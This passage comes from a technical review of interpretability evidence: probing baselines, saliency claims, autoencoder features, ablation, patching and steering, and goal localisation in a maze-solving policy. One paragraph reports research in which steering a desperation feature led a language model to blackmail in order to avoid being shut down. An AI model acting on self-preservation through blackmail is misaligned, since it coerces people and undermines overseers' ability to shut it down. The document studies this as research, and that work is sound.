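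Critics accept the need for a baseline but question the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. The best strategy for the control is therefore to memorise, which makes it a rather unnatural comparison. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a different kind of probe reached 74.5% on the control task and looked like the least selective probe, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. One explanation is that the activations made the words easy to identify, so the high control score was only partly due to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which accounts for the effort a probe needs as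 well as its accuracy.

Barez and colleagues still take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That is reasonable, but high selectivity doesn't show that the network computed the property, because a selective probe might do just as well on the raw input.

### New episodes and names chosen in advance

If a researcher splits frames at random into training and test sets, most test frames will have a near-copy in the training set. A probe can then score well by recognising the episode. Holding out whole episodes prevents this, unless the episodes are alike. In a deterministic game, a fixed policy produces the same episode every time, so the test also needs random starts or new levels. Testing on a new task also rules out the possibility that the feature tracks some regularity of the training task that happens to coincide with the concept it is named after.

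Naming features requires a similar precaution. With thousands of features to choose from, a researcher who names them after looking at the frames where they are most active will find a plausible interpretation for some of them. If the researcher first writes down the name and the kinds of frames in which the feature should and shouldn't fire, new episodes can show that the name is wrong.

Researchers have often used saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour without testing the explanation experimentally. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about game-playing agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that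 an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues suggest a fixed form for these claims: if a certain object is salient, the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They tested three claims of this form by changing the state of the game and redrawing the maps.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A well-known interpretation is that trained agents learn to aim at a gap in the wall, and the saliency map was bright around the gap. An agent that recognised gaps should respond similarly to one in a new place. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks, the gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a gap, though it could still aim at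 gaps only where it usually found them in training.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways, such as resetting the score to zero at intervals or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's rewards changed to different degrees, often because it died early, but the pattern of the score's saliency over time stayed almost the same. The saliency map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how or how much.

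The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to watch for them. Over 1,000 frames of one episode, one of the five enemies showed this relation, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁸). When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, that enemy's correlation fell to −0.028 (p = 0.75). The first p-value was calculated as if 1,000 neighbouring frames were independent observations, which makes a coincidence in one episode look almost certain to be a real relation.

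### A Ms. Pacman network

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained a small deep Q-network to play Ms. Pacman. The network's only input is the current frame. DuPlessie then fitted a sparse autoencoder to the 512 units of the last hidden layer. The autoencoder has 2,048 features, exactly 50 of which are active at a time. About 80% of the features never fired in 1,000 games.

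Feature 55 fired in about 1% of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen. It raised the scores for moving up or continuing left and lowered those for turning back. Feature 1410 fired while the player was losing its last life, when the game ignores the joystick. DuPlessie concludes that some features show an internal understanding that no one could have discovered from the network's outputs, and that the network learned the concept of losing the last life although the concept was of no use to it.

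The nine scores are weighted sums of this layer's features, so each feature's effect on them is certain and can be calculated from the weights. The features' names are less certain, because they are based on looking at the frames where each feature fired, without a baseline or a test on new games. Feature 55's correlation with choosing left also has a simple alternative explanation, which is that a player moving left along the bottom got there by choosing left and will usually keep doing so, whatever the feature represents.

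The claim that outputs could not have revealed feature 1410 is hard to accept, because the feature pushes the scores up and to the right, and anyone who recorded the nine scores as the player died could have seen this. A last layer of 512 units can hold information that nine scores don't show, but feature 1410 is a poor example because it has a clear effect on the scores.

The feature may still have been useful. Q-learning trains the network to predict future reward, which is zero after the last life is lost. Recognising this moment helps the network predict the right value, even though it doesn't help it choose an action. To test this explanation, one could check whether feature 1410 lowers all nine scores. One could also look for the same feature in an untrained network, because the frames in which the player dies may be distinctive enough to produce it without any learning.

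### An agent that guesses a hidden rule

In the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), an agent puts objects into four buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* used two hidden rules, each of which assigns every shape to a bucket. No shape has the same bucket under both:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
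| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The trained agent often begins with a move that fits rule 2. If the game rejects it, the agent switches to rule 1. The study searched activations from the points where the network makes its choice for features of the shape and bucket in each move. It kept every feature with at least 80% precision, the share of moves where the feature fired in which the concept was present. It then measured recall, the share of moves with the concept in which at least one of these features fired. Recall was 79% for shapes and 100% for buckets.

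The perfect result for buckets is the least informative, because the bucket is part of the action and activations at the point of choice have to encode it. Part of the correlation also comes from the autoencoder's extra loss term, which trained it to predict the agent's action scores, so that part isn't a discovery. A fairer test would train the autoencoder without that term, or use activations from before the agent has chosen an object.

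Grouping features, as the study does, also makes high recall easier to reach. Adding a feature never lowers recall, but each one brings its own false alarms. When any of the selected features for a bucket fired, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time, even though each feature alone was at least 80% precise. The study acknowledges that grouping can hide this kind of redundancy.

One feature fires at the start of an episode, when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1, and these moves succeed about half the time. The feature could represent the agent trying out rule 2, but it could equally well represent "circle to bucket 1 on the first move". The description also comes from only the 64 decisions at which the feature was most active. A feature that represents the rule should fire for all four shapes.

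Even that would leave a problem, because the agent's moves determine what evidence it sees. If it always starts with a rule 2 move, then "the rule is rule 1" and "the game rejected my first move" are true in exactly the same episodes, so any feature that tracks one also tracks the other. Forcing the agent to start with a rule 1 move would separate them, because a rejection would then mean the rule is rule 2.

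### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about networks using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the coin feature, the three rungs are:

- **association:** does the agent go left more often when the feature fires? Yes, 82% against 18%.
- **intervention:** does it go left more often when we switch the feature on? If the feature is a by-product, it goes left 50% of the time either way.
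- **counterfactual:** in this frame, where the feature fired and the agent went left, would it have gone right with the feature off?

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request, that is evidence that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence that the layer affects refusal on the requests tested, but not that it is *the* mechanism of refusal. Joshi and colleagues place sparse autoencoder features and automatic descriptions of them on the lowest rung, because a description can predict when a feature fires without showing what the feature does.

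We can test a counterfactual claim about a single decision by changing the feature and running the network again on the same input, with the same memory. We can't do this with a patient who took a drug, because nobody can observe how that patient would have done without it. It therefore seems too pessimistic to regard counterfactual claims about single decisions as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. To compare whole episodes, we also have to repeat the environment's random events. Counterfactuals about concepts, such as what the agent would have done if it had represented the coin as being on the right, are harder to test because we may not know which change in the activations corresponds to that difference.

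Even evidence from the correct rung of the causal ladder may fit several explanations. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence, together with the stated assumptions, allows only one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting just one unit to zero never changes the output, because the other still equals X. The behaviour is therefore consistent with the output depending on A alone, on B alone, or on both. Preferring the simplest explanation can't decide between A and B, because they are symmetrical.

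A different intervention settles which of A and B affect the output. If X is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, so A has an effect. The same test shows that B has one too, so the only explanation left is that both do. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

The least evidence that each claim needs is roughly this:

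| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| The feature and the action go together | A correlation across many separate episodes, corrected for the number of features tried |
| The activations encode a fact | A probe that works on held-out episodes and does much worse with arbitrary labels |
| Training made the fact easier to read | The same probe does worse on the raw observation and on untrained copies of the network |
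| The feature's name is right | Someone fixes the name first, and it predicts when the feature fires in new situations that separate it from rival names |
| The policy uses the feature | Changing the feature changes the action in the expected way, and more than a random change of equal size does |
| The feature made the difference to this action | Running the same input and memory again with only the feature changed gives a different action |
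| The feature is the only route to the action | Interventions that rule out the other routes |
| The policy pursues an outcome | Its actions still tend towards that outcome when the circumstances change and the usual path no longer leads there |

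## What does changing a feature prove?

Suppose again that an agent runs towards a coin, and that one direction in its activations tracks which side the coin is on. Researchers can change the activations along this direction in several ways to find out whether the agent uses it. They have used all of these methods on maze, Sokoban and chess networks, and each tests something slightly different.

### Ablation, patching, clamping and steering

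Let h be the list of activations and w a direction of length one, so that the feature's value is w·h. The usual interventions all add some multiple of w and leave the rest of h alone:

h′ = h + δw

Only δ differs. Suppose the feature's value is 3 when the coin is on the left, −3 when it is on the right, and 1 on average. In a frame with the coin on the left, the interventions do the following:

| Intervention | δ | New value | Question |
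|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −w·h | 0 | Does the action change if the feature's value is zero? |
| Mean ablation | μ − w·h | 1 | Does the action depend on how the value here differs from the average, μ? |
| Patching | w·h_A − w·h | −3 | What would the policy do here if this feature had its value from situation A? |
| Clamping | c − w·h | c | What does the policy do when the feature has the value c, whatever it observes? |
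| Steering | α | 3 + α | How far does a push of size α shift the action? |

To patch a feature, the researcher runs the policy on situation A (the coin on the right) and saves the feature's value, then runs the policy on the frame with the coin on the left and overwrites the feature with the saved value. The choice of A determines what the test measures. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that deal with the language. For the coin feature, A should differ only in the coin's side. If an enemy has also moved, either difference could have caused a change in the action.

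For a sparse autoencoder feature with strength αᵢ and direction uᵢ, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* multiplies the strength by a factor s:

h′ = h + (s − 1) αᵢuᵢ

Setting s = 0 removes the feature, and setting s above 1 amplifies it. Adding only this difference preserves any part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Zero is often an arbitrary value for a feature. If the coin feature had the value 8 for a coin on the left and 2 for one on the right, setting it to zero would push it past the value for "right", so the ablation would be strong steering. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these interventions on one scale, λ, where 1 is the feature's value in the present situation, −1 is its value in the opposite one, and 0 is halfway between. When the coin is on the left, zero ablation is a dose of about −1.7.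 Mean ablation has no fixed dose either, because the mean depends on the data.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching between a run that shows a behaviour and a run that doesn't. Copying a value from the run without the behaviour into the run with it tests whether the original value was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Copying a value the other way tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

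Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give different answers. Suppose an agent jumps only if an enemy is near and the agent is on the ground, and that it has one feature for each fact. In one run both facts hold, and in the other neither does. Changing either feature in the first run prevents the jump, so both are necessary. Restoring just one in the second run doesn't produce a jump, so neither is sufficient. If an agent instead has two redundant coin detectors, either of which makes it turn left, restoring one is sufficient, but neither is necessary because silencing just one has no effect. Someone who ran only the necessity test would wrongly conclude that the agent uses neither detector.

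A feature can also be sufficient for a behaviour without performing much of the computation behind it. If a unit near the output combines everything the earlier layers have computed, copying in its value can restore the behaviour without any of those layers, because the value already contains their result.

### How redundancy hides a feature

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that this is common in neural networks, because many units in each layer act at once and some have similar effects. In a related problem, called preemption, one component produces an effect and also suppresses another component that could produce it. Removing the first lets the second take effect, so the output may barely change. Changing one component at a time systematically misses such causes.

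*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when an attention layer was removed from a language model, changes in later layers restored some of the lost score. The effect was strongest for middle layers, where about 70% was restored. At that rate, a layer that contributed 10 points to a word's score would seem to contribute only 3.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that components "switch on" to make this repair. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the dose λ on these neurons and measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a line:

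E(λ) = b + γλ

In 52 cases γ was negative. For example, if b = 1 and γ = −3, the direction contributes −2 in the intact model (λ = 1), opposing the correct verdict, and +1 at λ = 0. The direction follows the same rule at both values, although the change looks like a rescue. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, which makes a backup that switches on at some threshold less likely. The proportion of opposing directions may not hold more widely, because the researchers picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

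If silencing one feature has no effect, it is worth changing it by several different amounts, silencing it together with likely substitutes, and running the sufficiency test before concluding that the policy doesn't use it.

### Blinding a CoinRun agent to hazards

A study of a CoinRun agent shows a good way to test a feature's name. The researchers trained a network without memory for about 2 billion steps on randomly generated levels. They estimated how much each activation in a middle layer contributed to the network's predicted chance of success. This method, called attribution, multiplies each activation by the prediction's average slope with respect to that activation as the whole layer is scaled from zero to its actual values. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and what it would be if the whole layer were at zero.

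The researchers condensed these contributions into a few directions and named each after the parts of the screen where it was strongest. One responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. To blind the agent to a hazard, they edited the weights M of the next layer so that it no longer received anything along the hazard's direction v, taken here to have length one:

M′ = M(I − vvᵀ)

This is a permanent zero ablation. If the names were right, each edit should make the agent fail because of that hazard and leave its other skills intact. The table gives the share of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause:

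| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Failures from buzzsaws rose about 34-fold, while the other kinds of failure did not increase. This is much better evidence than a drop in the overall score, which almost any damage could cause. The second edit had a less specific effect. Failures from enemies moving right rose eightfold, though enemies can change direction during a level.

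The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited agent did much better than that, so it must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Repeating the edit made the agent at most about 50% blind to them before its other abilities suffered.

The researchers could name these features only in networks trained on many levels. This led to their diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to develop interpretable features for those aspects of its task that vary enough in training, and only for those. In CoinRun, the arrangement of objects varies from level to level, and the clear features were for objects. A network trained on only a few levels can memorise them. When the researchers trained a network on 100 levels, its estimate rose smoothly, as if it had memorised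 how many steps remained, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects.

To test the hypothesis, two researchers judged features from networks trained on different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. On average, they found 20% of the features interpretable with 100 training levels, 68% with 10,000 and 84% with 100,000. The networks' success on new levels rose from about 63% to 97% and then 99%. The judgements were subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven. If the hypothesis is right, there may be no clear feature for an aspect that never varies, such as the coin's place at the end of every level.

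### Would any disturbance do the same?

Large changes to a network's activations often make it perform worse, whatever their direction, so the basic check is to repeat the intervention with a random direction of equal size.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* compares features in this way in two robot policies. In OpenVLA, the researchers removed features one at a time. Success fell from 68.0% to 48.8% on average when they removed features whose activity changed at key moments of the robot's movement, but was 68.7% when they removed randomly chosen features. In one layer of the other policy, π0.5, removing the selected features lowered success from 96.4% to 0.8%, but removing random ones also lowered it to 73.0%, so much of that layer is evidently sensitive to any change.

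Removing random features is a fair control only if it changes the activations about as much as removing the selected features does, and removing a barely active feature changes them very little. For OpenVLA, features that were highly active throughout the task are a better control. Removing those lowered performance by only 4.5 points, which makes it more likely that the timing of the selected features matters.

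A random direction is also a weak control in a large network, because it will mostly miss whatever the later layers depend on. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) add a stricter control in *Represented but Not Used*. They studied language models that navigate small grids or shop on a simulated website, and learned a steering direction from how activations differ between better and worse actions. For the control, they shuffled which activations were paired with which action values, then learned a direction of equal size from the mismatched data. Neither this direction nor a random one consistently reproduced the steering effect.

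### Activations outside their normal range

Changing activations along even a well-chosen direction can put the network in a state that no observation would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all normal activations, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle.

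This may be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, adding v doesn't change the result. But an abnormal state can also activate a pathway that normal inputs leave inactive. The action may then change in the predicted way for a reason unrelated to how the policy normally works.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units and output are

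h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network copies its input to the output through h₃. Unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

Now take the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂ and ignores h₃. Patch along it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

1. The activations in the two runs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
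2. Their values along v differ by 4 × 0.71 = 2.83.
3. Adding 2.83v, or (2, 2, 0), to the activations for input 1 gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The output is exactly what the network would give for input 5, but h₃ still has the value 1. The change came through h₂, which is inactive on every normal input. The direction v passed the test, and so seems to carry the input, because h₁ varies with the input and h₂ affects the output.

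Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. When completing a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model ranks "Mary" above "John". They trained a direction in one layer to reverse this ranking when the value along it was patched in from a sentence with the names in the other order. Patching this direction reduced Mary's lead by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire layer, which includes the direction, slightly increased the lead.

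They propose splitting the direction into a part that the next weight matrix maps to zero and the remainder, then patching along the remainder alone. In this layer, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the model's running total, where other evidence located the signal, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A figure above 100% means that, on average, patching made the model score the wrong name above the right one.

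Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Some of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used to find the direction. They argue that such cases are facts about the geometry of activations, and that the proposed check can reject good explanations. Their example is h₃ in the three-unit network, which is the direction (0, 0, 1). The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the full direction moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching with this part alone moves it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

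That result depends on the vector's shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define the check as patching along the whole line that contains the remaining part, which is equivalent to rescaling that part to length one. The output then reaches 5, so h₃ passes. But v passes too, because the network has only one output, which depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The three-unit network is therefore a good illustration of the illusion, but we can't use it to determine whether the check works.

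Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since patching along the trained direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. They also accept that the roles in the three-unit network depend on the choice of coordinates. The two groups still disagree mainly about how often the problem arises in practice.

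Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, so Liu and Chen knew which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two measures of how far the changed activations lie from normal ones scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at detecting these interventions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

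A test on units later in the network worked better. It restricts those units to the ranges they have in normal runs with the same output and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range, but it was unreliable when each unit stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range units. The figure was about 30% in one Qwen2.5-7B setting, where Liu and Chen barred the search from using the genuine direction. When planted pathways were present, searches that optimised for the desired output usually used them. The danger therefore seems greatest for directions trained to produce the effect.

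### A changed action changes every later input

Most of these checks come from language models that produce a single answer. A policy acts again and again, and each action affects what it observes next. If steering changes the action at a step with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one changed action in T steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If steering changes each action independently with probability p = 0.05, an episode of T = 40 actions has about an 87% chance of containing at least one changed action, although only two actions per episode change on average. "Steering changed 5% of actions" and "steering altered most episodes" can therefore describe the same experiment. The changes may instead cluster in a few episodes, which would lower the 87% figure.

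Robotics researchers call a similar problem compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a small mistake can take a robot into a situation that its training demonstrations did not include, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Because of this problem, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) gives guarantees about a policy's performance on the states that the policy itself reaches.

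A small change to a policy's activations can compound over an episode. At one layer of OpenVLA, a sparse autoencoder reproduced 99.9% of the variance in the activations. When the researchers replaced the activations with this reconstruction, without removing any features, the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. The robot typically stopped moving and stayed stuck because the camera image then hardly changed. π0.5 kept a success rate of at least 95% under the same procedure. Anyone who intervenes through an autoencoder should therefore first run whole episodes with the reconstruction alone, unless the method preserves what the autoencoder misses.

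Researchers can measure the effect per step by giving the original and altered policies the same recorded observations and counting how often their actions differ. They can measure it per episode by running both policies from the same starting states and comparing the outcomes. Both measurements are necessary because the outcome may stay the same after many changed actions or change after just one.

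Luo and colleagues measured how steering affected both decisions and success on 100 grid maps. In a model with 7 billion weights, steering changed 24.2% of decisions and raised the success rate from 14% to 30%. In a larger model, it changed more decisions (37.3%) but raised the success rate less, from 59% to 68%.

### Which features steer

Features that are easy to read may still have little effect. Luo and colleagues could predict which action was better by probing the models' activations, but steering along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. It would help to know in advance which features are worth testing.

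Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary notes, suggests looking at what a feature connects to. Researchers asked a language model for the colour of grass and found two features that both responded to text about green and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing.

The two features had different effects because they connected to different later features, which the researchers ranked by the weights between the features and by how often the features were active together. The effective feature led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other led to features for the numerical codes that computers use for colours. The researchers therefore tested this second feature by asking the model for green's code, and suppressing the feature changed the model's answer from green's code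 to blue's. Someone who had tested the feature only on the first question would have concluded that it did nothing.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which steered the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when given the texts that activated each feature most strongly, 0.446 when also given the words each feature promoted, and 0.355 when given the later features as well. Connections to later features therefore help to choose candidates, but they predict the effect too poorly to replace the intervention.

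Anthropic also tested features related to desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses. Only one of these features made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers added it to the activations. That feature's connections had suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than describing it. The result is evidence that adding the feature at the strength they used is sufficient to cause blackmail. To find out whether the model relies on this feature when it resorts to blackmail without steering, they would have to remove the feature in such a case.

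## Can internal features show which goal a policy pursues?

The agent that ran to the corner and ignored the cheese was one of 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues trained on the maze game. They placed the cheese at random within a top-right region, which ranged from a single square to 15×15 squares across the networks. In new mazes, the network trained with a 5×5 region sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) chose this network for the first detailed attempt to locate a goal inside a trained policy, reported in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

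### A choice between cheese and corner

The network has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze and moves a mouse, which starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to any square. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and the corner share a stretch and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square.

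They ran the policy once in each of 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the mouse was to go for the cheese.

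The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it only to about 82%. The group's first write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023), shows one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner and another where it won't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

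Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues several goals, depending on the context. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a goal. A fixed habit of heading up and right, interrupted by nearby cheese, could produce the same pattern without any representation of the corner. They also think that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, because an agent seeking only to get its reward soon would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. The evidence for this is thin. Dropping the straight-line distance as a predictor lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, and in 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, its coefficient was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

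### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels while moving the cheese and found 11 whose positive values moved with it. This shows that the layer encodes the cheese's position, but any filter that responds to yellow will track the cheese whether or not the policy needs its position. Some channels in an untrained copy of the network might do the same.

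One test of whether the policy uses the 11 channels was to overwrite their values with those from a second maze, the donor, and check whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. The action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the donor's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The 11% result, from donor mazes with the cheese in the same place, is the control for the 40% result. These donors still have different walls, and overwriting 11 channels with values from any other maze may disturb the network. The 29-point gap is therefore evidence that the policy uses the cheese's position. If both figures had been 40%, the channels would have mattered just as much, but "cheese-tracking" would have been the wrong name for how the policy uses them. Since 11% is above zero, the policy probably uses other information from these channels too.

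We also shouldn't expect the first figure to be close to 100%. Even a policy that relied entirely on these channels would make the same move if the donor's cheese lay in the same direction from the fork as the real cheese, or if the policy was going to the corner in both cases.

Mini and colleagues ran a second control with 11 other channels chosen at random. Here they measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

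| Channels overwritten | Donor with cheese in the same place | Donor with cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

These changes look tiny partly because they are averaged over all the squares, including corridors where little changes, so a large change at one fork barely affects the average. Only the cheese-tracking channels have more effect when the cheese's position differs, as expected if they track the cheese. But even with the cheese in the same place, they change the policy more than the random channels do, which counts against the hypothesis that they carry only the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues say that the result is weaker than they expected and suggest that they may have picked unusually influential channels.

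### Moving the target by hand

If the policy reads the cheese's position from these channels, writing a false position into them should send the mouse to that position. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11, to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner. For targets far from that route, the mouse often went towards the corner as usual.

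To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. For a direct path of t steps, with action aᵢ in state sᵢ, the score is

P = (π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₜ|sₜ))^(1/t)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves, so long and short paths can be compared. In 13×13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a smaller edit to all 11 channels (+1.0 each).

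These scores are useful only in comparison with each other and with the unedited policy, because they can be much higher than the success rate. Suppose a path has ten steps, and the policy moves correctly with probability 0.99 at each of nine corridor steps but only 0.01 at the one fork. The mouse almost never completes this path directly, yet the score is 0.63. Compared with the unedited policy, the edits raised the average score for targets at every distance from the usual route.

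Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further mechanisms for finding cheese outside the 11 channels. The gap could also arise because a single raised value only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces. Copying the full pattern of the 11 channels from the same maze with the cheese on the target square would distinguish between these explanations, because any remaining gap would have to come from other channels.

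The evidence of redundancy within the 11 channels is better. According to the first write-up, setting channel 55 to zero only slightly reduced the cheese's influence on the mouse, and raising a value in channel 88 had nearly the same effect as raising one in channel 55. Channel 42 also tracks the cheese, but editing it affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. So the 11 channels don't all affect the later layers in the same way.

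### Subtracting the cheese

Another way to edit the policy uses the difference between two runs of the network. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations h with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it, and subtracted the difference at every later step:

v = h(cheese) − h(no cheese)
h′ = h − v

At the starting square, the subtraction just restores the activations of a maze without cheese. The activations change once the mouse moves, so the subtraction is not guaranteed to work elsewhere. In 100 mazes, it greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent.

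Adding the cheese vector did nothing. If the vector carried a desire for cheese, adding it should have changed some of the mouse's decisions to go elsewhere. The result makes sense if the vector carries the information that there is cheese at a certain spot, because the network already has that information. Subtracting the vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, whereas weakening the desire itself should work wherever the cheese is. In many mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave as if the cheese were hidden, although in a few it did not.

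The same method gave a vector for the corner. Mini and colleagues edited the maze to open a path to the extreme top right, recorded the activations, and subtracted the activations recorded in the original maze. Adding this vector drew the mouse further into the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. They suggest that the vector raises the priority of going to the corner. Because the two mazes differ in their walls, the vector may instead carry the information that a path to the corner is open. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both at once.

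### Between the cheese's position and the move

A feature can encode a position without showing that the policy will go there. A follow-up on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), found channels in the last convolutional layer that seem to signal "go up" or "go right". When channel 121 was highly active and the cheese was in the region where it appeared during training, the path to the cheese almost always led up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of 1,000 mazes where the channel was highly active, but it usually missed the cheese.

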